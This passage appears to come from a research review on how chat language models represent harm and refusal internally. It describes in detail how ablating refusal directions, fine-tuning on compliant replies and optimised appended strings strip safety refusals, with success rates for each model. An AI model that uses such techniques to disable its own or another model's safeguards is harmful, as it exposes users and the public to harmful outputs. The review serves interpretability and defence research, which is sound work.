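| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | Moves towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Generally stays "Certainly" |

In ordinary use, the harmfulness direction had caused refusals of harmless requests. If it did so only by making words of refusal more probable, it should have reinforced the "No" here. Instead, the first row, which is the most important, shows that it produced the affirmative answer, as we would expect if later layers treated the request as more harmful.

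The second and fourth rows are weaker evidence, since a vector with no influence on this task would also leave the answers unchanged. But subtracting the refusal direction from *harmless* requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the vector does influence the answer. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The result is what one would expect if the direction signals a negative reply.

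The researchers also added the two vectors to different sets of tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, to change how the network represents the original request without altering the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the earlier tokens. The main comparison therefore varies both the direction and where it is added.

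A follow-up experiment removes part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues took the harmful-minus-harmless difference at several neighbouring positions and added each resulting vector to the same tokens, those before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the vector from the last request token changed the most answers to "Certainly". So where a vector is taken from matters even when it is added to the same tokens. The experiment did not test adding the harmfulness direction to every token, which would have completed the comparison.

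The wording of the question also differed between models. These fairly small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so the researchers looked for a wording that worked in each one. They describe their study as an existence proof and say that the two concepts might also be interleaved or encoded in other ways.

### How separate the two directions are

How close the two directions are depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed them at the same two positions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and found the same pattern in chat models from five families. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the directions are close together around the middle of the network and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. It would therefore be hard to change one without the other by intervening in the middle layers.

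Chua and colleagues also looked at the activations during the first 32 tokens of a reply. To find a refusal direction, they compared refusals with compliant replies to the same harmful requests. This is cleaner than comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, because the harm is the same on both sides. In the late layers, this direction aligned with the refusal direction from the template, and a harm direction from the reply aligned with the one from the request. However, they had obtained the compliant replies by ablating the template's refusal direction, so some of the alignment between the two refusal directions may result from this method.

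In these readings, the harm signal for one group of reworded requests was weak before the reply began and became strong only as the model wrote harmful text. The refusal direction was active at the end of the template for these same requests, but the model complied anyway, so activity there evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts for each token. At every layer, it finds the direction of harm almost perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. This disagrees with the result for Llama-3.1, where the two nearly coincide in the middle layers. The models differ, but how the directions are defined probably matters too. Chua and colleagues subtracted harmless requests from harmful ones at both prompt positions, so both of their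 vectors can contain the difference in harm, and some overlap is unsurprising.

The multilingual model detects harm in a band of middle layers shared across languages, but how often it refuses depends on the language. This would be hard to explain if detecting harm and refusing were a single step. The effect of adding the model's harm direction once, at a middle layer, faded before the output. A similar addition made Llama-3 refuse most harmless requests, so how strongly harm detection is connected to refusal varies a good deal between models.

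"Harmfulness" may also be too broad a name. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions, while its refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.89 with their refusal directions. In the reply inversion task on harmful requests from this category, subtracting either its own harmfulness direction or the one for adult content changed the answer to "No" for 100% of requests. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32%, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%. The network seems to have several related representations of harm, which lead to a more uniform representation of refusal.

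### Harm remains readable after refusal is gone

If refusing is a separate step, training should be able to remove it without erasing the model's representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Afterwards the models accepted harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of these requests at the last request token hardly changed, even with more training examples.

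The same experiment gave a less clear-cut result at the last template token. Activations there still differed between harmful and harmless requests, although the fine-tuned model now accepted both. The two groups should have looked much the same if that position distinguished requests only by whether the model would refuse them. Adding the difference to harmless requests made the model refuse at a high rate, though slightly less often after training on more examples. Part of what fine-tuning changed may therefore be how computation downstream of both positions uses the refusal signal.

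Because the harmfulness score persisted, the researchers used it to build a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It computes the score while the model reads a request and flags the request as harmful if the score is above zero. Besides the model itself, it needs only the two cluster centres, which the researchers estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to detect harmful requests. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first for Latent Guard and then for Llama Guard 3.

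| Requests | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful, but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmful, with an added string | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasively reworded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a prepared prompt | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

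Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Each row contains only harmless or only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on the four harmful rows and zero on the first row, which is harmless. Latent Guard's good results on both kinds of request in Llama-2 are therefore more convincing than any single figure.

The second row matters most for the question of mechanism. Among the harmful requests that each model accepted, Latent Guard classed nearly all of Llama-2's as harmful, but it classed 41% of Llama-3's and 45% of Qwen2's as harmless. The clustering test's suggestion that the models register harm and then comply anyway therefore has less support in Llama-3 and Qwen2. Some of the missed cases may be due to the detector's threshold of zero, which the researchers chose for simplicity and did not claim was the best.

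The detector transfers poorly to other kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to chatbots, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions detected 34.0% and 31.7% of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama-2 version detected 72.7%, but it also classed almost two thirds of the safe messages as unsafe. On the sexual content in a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5%. Adding about 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful centre raised this to 94.1%.

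That repair fits the finding that different categories of harm have different directions, since a centre computed from one range of harms may lie far from harms in another. It also limits the claim that harm stays readable after fine-tuning, because the researchers showed this only for requests resembling those they used to compute the centres.

### What a token's embedding can reveal

The directions in these experiments come from activations in which attention has already combined information from many tokens. A token's embedding, by contrast, is the same wherever the token occurs, so "kill" enters the network as the same vector in "kill the lights" and "kill my neighbour".

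If altering this vector stops the model from refusing the second request, the refusal depended on the word "kill", at least in that sentence. But the vector contains nothing about lights or neighbours, so the experiment cannot show where the network distinguished the two requests. That must happen in later layers, after attention has combined information from the words. Interventions on embeddings can therefore show that a refusal depends on particular tokens, but not where the model judges the whole request. Leaving out the template tokens has the same limitation, since it changes only the input.

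In the clustering test, the last template token is always the same but the last request token varies, so a difference in means at the last request token may partly reflect the words that harmful and harmless requests happen to end with. This is unlikely to explain the whole harmfulness direction, because it is hard to see how a vector for final words could change the model's answer to a question about harm, as the harmfulness direction does in the reply inversion task.

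Most work on single trigger tokens concerns the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also compared chat models with their base models, token by token, and found that safety training had changed the output probabilities far more for the first few tokens than for later ones, a pattern it called shallow alignment.

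Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, based a defence on this observation. They recorded the first token of a model's refusals, which for Llama-2 was "I" on all 50 harmful requests. Their method starts every reply with one of the recorded tokens and lets the model write the rest as usual. Across four chat models, it substantially reduced harmful replies to disguised requests, and the models remained useful on harmless requests.

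The models did not refuse harmless requests when their replies began with "I", so the token must work together with something in the request. Information about harm is therefore still available after the reply has begun, which agrees with the harm signal that Chua and colleagues found during replies. Gu and colleagues used only one token because longer openings constrain the reply too much. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the opening "I'm sorry" leads a base model to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike.

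Training a model on replies with fixed openings can make its refusals depend on superficial features of a request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the replies used in safety training into a statement of refusal and an explanation, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to over-refusal. Formulaic openings made models more sensitive to surface cues even when the openings contained no words of refusal. A model trained on such replies may learn to associate an alarming word in the request with a familiar opening, which would explain how it can refuse a question about strangling options while its harmfulness score stays low.

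## Many directions that each control refusal

Arditi and colleagues' procedure kept only the best candidate, so it found one refusal direction per model and couldn't show whether others would have worked as well. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for more in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found many. Each model has continuous regions of directions that control refusal, and some of these directions hardly affect one another. It is harder to establish whether each direction belongs to a separate mechanism.

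### Training a vector to control refusal

The researchers set two requirements for the vector. Adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless requests. The second requirement rules out vectors whose removal stops refusals only by garbling the output.

Their loss has an addition term, an ablation term and a retain term, one for each of these three effects. The retain term is zero if ablation doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests.

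In Llama-3 8B, the researchers varied the balance between the addition and ablation terms. With a reasonable mixture, ablating the resulting vector led to harmful replies more than 80% of the time. Without the ablation term, this fell to about 20%. Gradient descent can therefore find a direction that is sufficient for refusal but hardly necessary.

The researchers generated the reference replies with the older difference-in-means direction, ablating it to produce sample answers and adding it to produce sample refusals, so the new vectors learned to reproduce its effects. The researchers acknowledge that training every vector on the same replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

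Ablating the trained vectors was no more effective than ablating the difference in means. With either kind of vector, the success rate on one benchmark of harmful requests averaged about 72% across the seven models. But the trained vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

| Model | No intervention | Difference in means ablated | Trained vector ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
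| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, the loss in truthfulness shrank by 40%. The single-direction study left open whether truthfulness suffers because it shares a signal with refusal or because the chosen vector happens to overlap with a separate signal. The smaller loss helps answer this, because if another vector stops refusals equally well with less damage to truthfulness, part of the original damage must have come from the choice of vector. The remaining loss of about three points fits either explanation.

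### Concept cones

Suppose two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, each control refusal. A mixture of them is λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each to include. The set of all mixtures with non-negative weights, excluding the zero vector, is a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if every direction in it meets their two requirements for refusal.

Take b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). Their cone is the upper right quarter of the plane.

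| Weights (λ₁, λ₂) | Mixture | Direction of length one | In the cone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 4, 3 | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | Yes |
| 3, 4 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| 3, −4 | (3, −4) | (0.6, −0.8) | No |

If this is a refusal cone, adding any of the first four directions makes the model refuse more, and ablating any of them makes it refuse less. The mixture (3, 4) is the difference in means from the earlier worked example, which would then be one of infinitely many refusal directions. The last mixture adds some of b₁ but subtracts b₂, so its two parts have opposing effects on refusal.

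To find higher-dimensional cones, the researchers trained several perpendicular basis vectors together. They computed the three losses on random mixtures of these vectors and on the vectors themselves, which lie at the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. They then tested each cone by ablating 256 randomly drawn directions from it, one at a time.

The researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Five isn't a sharp limit, because more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect as the dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest samples became much less effective at five dimensions, and the researchers used its four-dimensional cone for further tests. Cones kept working at higher dimensions in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models have wider residual streams (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the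 1.5B model). Nearly all sampled directions still caused refusals when added, even in cones where many didn't prevent refusals when ablated.

The sampled directions also differed in which requests they affected. For each harmful request, the researchers tried several directions from the Gemma cone and kept the most successful result. With few attempts, this worked better than randomly sampling the same number of replies under one fixed direction. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, because random variation between replies had a larger effect than the choice of direction.

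### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Ablating one direction leaves the component along any perpendicular direction unchanged at the place where the ablation happens, but it can change that component in later layers. For example, ablating b₂ from the activation (5, 5) gives (5, 0), so the component along b₁ is still 5. If the next layer adds half of the b₂ component to the b₁ component, the b₁ component rises to 7.5 without the ablation but stays at 5 with it.

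Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and measured how strongly the activations expressed each one across the layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. An extra loss term penalises any change. They left the last tenth of the layers out of this term because including them constrained the output too much.

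Even so, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any one of them produced more harmful replies than ablating a random vector, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the ones before. Because results varied widely between training runs, the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. The search might therefore have produced many other sets of directions.

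Such a direction could be a quirk of the network that no real input ever affects. To check, the researchers optimised strings of text which, when appended to a harmful request, would lower its component along the first independent direction. The strings did so, which shows that inputs can affect the direction. They also stopped refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. But the optimisation rewarded the strings for making the model comply as well as for lowering the component, so the drop in refusals may have had other causes.

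### Several mechanisms, or several handles on one?

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. Their best evidence comes from ablating the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The rate of harmful replies rose with each direction removed, and with four or more removed it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce such an increase.

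A single mechanism could produce much the same pattern, with both a cone and a cumulative effect. Suppose later layers apply a single test and refuse whenever the component along r = (0.6, 0.8) is above 4.5. The harmful activation (5, 5) has a component of 7, so the model refuses. Ablating b₁ lowers it to 4 and ablating b₂ lowers it to 3, so either is enough to stop the refusal. Ablating any mixture in the cone also stops it, with the weakest effect at the edges. Ablating both b₁ and b₂ lowers the component to zero, further than either does alone.

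Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested for a shared mechanism more directly. They compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: the difference in means, one trained to predict suitable replies, and one trained on preferences between replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they estimated which connections between model components carried its effect to the output. They then kept the most important connections as a circuit and reset all others to their values without the vector.

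In both models, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also carried the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. The entries that mattered in each vector also overlapped more than the cosines between the vectors suggest. In Gemma, setting 85% of the entries to zero, chosen by their estimated influence, left most of the effect intact, and the remaining entries overlapped well beyond chance.

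This is good evidence that the vectors all control refusal through one mechanism, at least from the point of intervention onwards. But Cheng and colleagues applied all the vectors at the same layer and examined only the connections after it, so they could not have detected separate mechanisms that feed into that layer. They also did not test representationally independent directions, which are the strongest candidates for separate mechanisms.

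Comparing layers might help, because two separate circuits may act at different depths. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried this in Gemma 2 9B for refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, and removed the features associated with each kind of refusal. Removing the harm features did almost nothing in an early layer but increased compliance with harmful requests in a middle and a late layer. Removing the self-reference features had a small effect that changed less with depth. Khindkar and Povarova take this as support for two separate circuits rather than two detectors feeding a common refusal mechanism.

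The data do little to settle the question. Each test used 10 to 20 requests, and in the middle layer the confidence interval for the self-reference effect includes zero. In the late layer, removing the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 on a five-point scale, which is what we would expect if both kinds of refusal shared a mechanism near the output.

Experiments on individual neurons have the same ambiguity. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods of ranking neurons by importance chose sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6% in each of four models, but edits based on either set could install refusal. The study attributes this to a redundant subspace, which is consistent with the many directions found in activations. This redundancy means that interventions at many places in a model can cause refusal, but those places may still lead to the same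 later computation. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that adding different refusal directions has much the same effect, although ablation shows that several components remain.

The evidence fits a network in which several partly separate signals feed into largely the same later layers. Such a network would appear to have several refusal mechanisms when researchers ablate the signals one by one, but a single mechanism when they add them.

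### Faster estimates of the subspace

Finding a cone by gradient descent takes hours on a laptop even for a model of modest size. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reduced this to seconds by training a classifier on stored activations, with no need to compute gradients through the language model. The classifier is nonlinear and separates harmful requests from harmless ones. At each activation xᵢ, its output f has a gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the direction in which the output rises fastest. The method averages over n activations:

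M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the perpendicular directions along which the classifier's output changes most. The method uses M to refit the classifier and repeats the procedure a few times.

Winninger then ablated one, three or five of these directions from Qwen models, including the Qwen 3 family, which can write out long reasoning before answering, and used judge models to measure the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

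| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

In the two largest models, no single direction was necessary for most refusals. Ablating up to ten random directions left their refusal rates unchanged, so the number of directions removed cannot explain the result for the 8B model. In the smallest model, random ablation alone roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, so its results are weaker evidence about refusal in particular. The 14B model kept most of its refusals even with five directions ablated, but its general knowledge scores fell, and Winninger could not explain why.

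These results concern a different kind of dimension from a cone's. Every direction in a cone should control refusal by itself, whereas Winninger counted how many directions had to be removed together. Most of the extra directions would not belong in a cone. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had hardly any effect, and the fifth had none. Since the classifier learned to separate harmful from harmless requests, some of these directions may represent harm or topic and contribute to refusal only indirectly.

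The directions also depend on how they are found. In recent open models, the difference in means and a trained classifier can give directions with a cosine similarity as low as 0.3. Narrow sets of prompts may cause part of this difference, since classifiers trained from different random starting points also give different directions.

A low cosine doesn't show that two vectors work differently, since Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same circuits behind vectors with cosines that low. It may not show any real similarity either, because unrelated directions overlap considerably when activations vary along only a few dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, out of thousands, in the activations of four models at the template token where the reply begins. At this token in Olmo 3, the study's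 chance threshold for the absolute cosine between two directions was 0.41.

### When a model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, so whether it refuses can depend on that text as well as on its activations. The chain of thought also makes refusal harder to score. For example, Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, so scoring can't rely on the first token.

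Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused, subtracted a difference-in-means refusal direction from its activations, and varied how they handled the chain of thought.

| Refusal direction | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
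|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Subtracted | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Subtracted | Removed | 70% |
| Subtracted | Written anew during the intervention | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the run with the direction subtracted | 48% |

Subtracting the direction stopped fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept. That reasoning had been heading towards refusal, and it evidently counteracted the change in the model's activations. In the last row, the activations were unchanged, but reasoning written under the earlier intervention was enough to make the model answer almost half the requests.

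The researchers conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the chain of thought, so a single direction cannot account for it. However, one direction was enough for 94% of requests when the intervention could also shape the reasoning, so the model may not need a second refusal direction. The written reasoning preserves the effect of earlier activations, so an intervention that leaves it in place changes only part of what leads to the answer. The researchers studied one model and did not test which statements in the reasoning made the difference.

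In other cases the reasoning supports refusal until shortly before the answer. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear classifier to predict refusal from activations and applied it at every token of the chain of thought. In reasoning models that often answered harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed template ends the chain of thought. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

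Yin and colleagues interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to other requests, so it could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. If so, the model recognises the harm throughout its reasoning but never decides to refuse. This wouldn't explain the drop at the end, since the request is still just as harmful.

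Models probably vary in how firmly they commit to refusing before they finish reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, depends on the model's representation of harm, but that its chain of thought can lead it into a refusal or out of one.

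## Whether different kinds of refusal share a mechanism

Most of the directions described so far came from harmful requests, but chat models also refuse for other reasons, such as when a user asks a text-only model to draw a portrait or leaves necessary details out of a question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared these refusals with safety refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, yet adding almost any of these directions makes a model refuse nearly everything. The effects of ablating the directions are much less uniform.

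### Eleven sets of requests

The researchers built 11 sets of requests from four existing benchmarks and sorted them into four kinds of refusal.

| Kind of refusal | Sets of requests |
|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | General harm, hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model is not qualified to give, and a second mixed set of unsafe requests |
| Limits of ability | Unsupported requests, such as transcribing a recording, and humanising requests, which assume that the model has a body or a life history |
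| Missing information | Incomplete requests and indeterminate ones, which have no definite answer |
| Over-refusal | Requests from XSTest |

In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, they computed a difference in means for each set between 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

The last set does not quite fit its label. XSTest contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that look dangerous, and the appendix describes the direction as unsafe requests minus safe ones. The direction therefore mostly concerns refusals of harmful requests. The researchers studied real over-refusal separately.

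### How far apart the directions are

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between pairs of the 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. The directions therefore overlap but are far from interchangeable.

The similarities varied widely around these typical values. The directions for hate speech and help with crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain such differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99.

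A clustering algorithm divided the directions into two groups, one for the six safety sets and XSTest and one for the four sets about ability and missing information. The boundary between the groups is not sharp, since the direction for professional advice was closer to the one for indeterminate requests (0.67) than to the one for general harm (0.51).

A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than it may seem, because ten of the directions start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for harmless, harmful and unsupported requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though the two refused groups would be no closer to each other than either is to the harmless group.

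Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own control. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each group. One prompt was unanswerable, for instance because it asked about a fictional person, and one was unsafe. The other two were slightly edited versions of these that a model should answer. The researchers subtracted each control from its refused prompt and compared the two resulting directions in three chat models and in versions of those models that they had trained to refuse both kinds of prompt.

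The cosines were between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most similar. Choosing that layer overstates the similarity, but it remained high in later layers too. With matched controls, then, refusals of unsafe and unanswerable requests have more in common than Joad and colleagues' typical figures suggest.

Son and colleagues found that classifiers transfer better from unsafe requests to unanswerable ones than the reverse. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also correctly classified 80% to 86% of unanswerable requests and their controls. One trained on unanswerable requests and their controls scored only 58% to 63% on the unsafe set, where guessing would give 50%. Much of what marks a request as unanswerable is apparently specific to that kind of request.

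### Adding any of the directions

Joad and colleagues tested adding the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. In each half, the unmodified model had refused 50 and answered 50, so both refusal rates should start at 50%. If the directions controlled separate mechanisms, one might expect adding the direction for missing information to have little effect on requests that weren't missing any.

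At full strength, though, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly with most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusal rates to only 65% for harmful requests and 70% for harmless ones, and left Qwen's at 50% and 47%.

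Any two directions look alike once adding them makes a model refuse everything, so adding them at lower strengths allows a better comparison. The table shows results for Gemma at four strengths. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Direction added | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
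| Unsupported requests | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Humanising requests | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Help with crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| General harm | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

The safety directions take effect at lower strengths, but the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones seems roughly the same. When the model wrongly refuses 66% of harmless requests, it refuses 98% of harmful ones with the crime direction and 100% with the humanising direction. The trade-offs could not differ much, however, because refusal of harmful requests is already close to its maximum at the weakest addition.

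The rates for harmless requests in the first column are puzzlingly low, as the unmodified model should have refused half of them. In similar runs on Llama, the unmodified model refused 44% of the harmful requests and only 26% of the harmless ones. The labels used to assemble the prompts evidently did not match the model's behaviour in these runs, so the size of the initial rise is uncertain.

Scoring may also make the directions look more alike. The classifier that counted refusals agreed with people on 96% of the XSTest replies on which three annotators were unanimous. The annotators disagreed about 11% of the replies, many of which asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before giving some help. In one case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the classifier counted the model's reply as a refusal because it asked what food the friend liked. A direction that makes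 the model ask for more information can therefore produce the same refusal rate as one that makes it object on moral grounds.

### How the model refuses

The wording of the refusal changed most between directions. When the researchers asked the model how to steal from an old lady, adding the humanising direction made it reply that it was an AI, not a person, and had no feelings or thoughts. Adding the direction for incomplete requests made it claim not to understand the question.

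Joad and colleagues then used a judge model to sort 25 replies for each direction by the reason given. In Gemma, the humanising and unsupported directions always produced refusals about the model's abilities, and most safety directions produced refusals about harm. The pattern was weaker in the other models. The humanising direction most often led to refusals about safety in Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%).

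Khindkar and Povarova tested adding a harm direction on requests that Gemma was already inclined to refuse, such as questions about its hidden instructions. Words about harm and refusal rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while the model still refused more than 80% of the time. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.1 and 2.2 per 100 tokens. The test used only ten prompts, and part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals, because the word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". But the results with random directions make it unlikely that any push of that size would have had the same effect.

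These directions may carry the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues found that every set of prompts covered many subjects, but the mix of subjects could still differ between sets. They rewrote prompts to keep the subject but call for a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions and added them to Gemma. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals for lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewritings changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by between −3 and +7. Only one of the six tests gives clear evidence that the reason for refusing can change independently of the topic.

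Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. They converted their directions into scores for output words. The component common to both kinds of refusal gave high scores to words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the kinds separated words such as "legal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently", and it became prominent only in the last layers. This difference may emerge less abruptly than it appears to, because they did not correct the measurement for the size of the activations, which usually grows through a network.

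The decision to refuse and the wording may also be harder to separate than this account implies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a small model's refusal direction down into features of style and attributes the direction's causal effect to a single feature, which produces the opening word "As". If beginning a reply in a certain style commits the model to refusing, the decision to refuse does not come before the style.

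### Removing the safety direction

For the ablation test, Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts and measured refusals on 47 requests from each set. Gemma had refused all of these requests before the intervention. The table shows the percentage that each model still refused.

| Set of requests | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0 | 11 | 4 |
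| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| General harm | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Mixed unsafe requests | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Humanising | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Unsupported | 45 | 38 | 28 |

Most safety refusals disappeared, but roughly 30% to 50% of refusals remained on most of the non-safety sets. The researchers conclude that those refusals rely partly on components outside the safety direction. The same figures are also evidence that the two kinds of refusal share some of their mechanism, because Gemma lost more than half its refusals even on requests unrelated to safety.

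Gemma's column is the most reliable because the researchers chose the requests based on Gemma's behaviour. They reused those requests for the other two models, which may not have refused all of them before the intervention. Llama's low figure for incomplete requests could therefore mean that it was already answering many of them. Llama's 43% on the mixed unsafe requests also doesn't fit a clean division between safety refusals and all other refusals.

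A second test makes ablation harder to interpret. The researchers ablated each of the 11 directions in turn and counted how many refusals disappeared across a common pool of requests. In Gemma, ablating any one of ten directions, including the one for general harm, removed 4% of refusals or less. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, in which ablating a safety direction removed nearly all safety refusals. Ablating another direction from the same benchmark as the general-harm set removed 76%, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the researchers used to compute the direction. A single failed ablation is therefore poor evidence that the refusals use a different mechanism.

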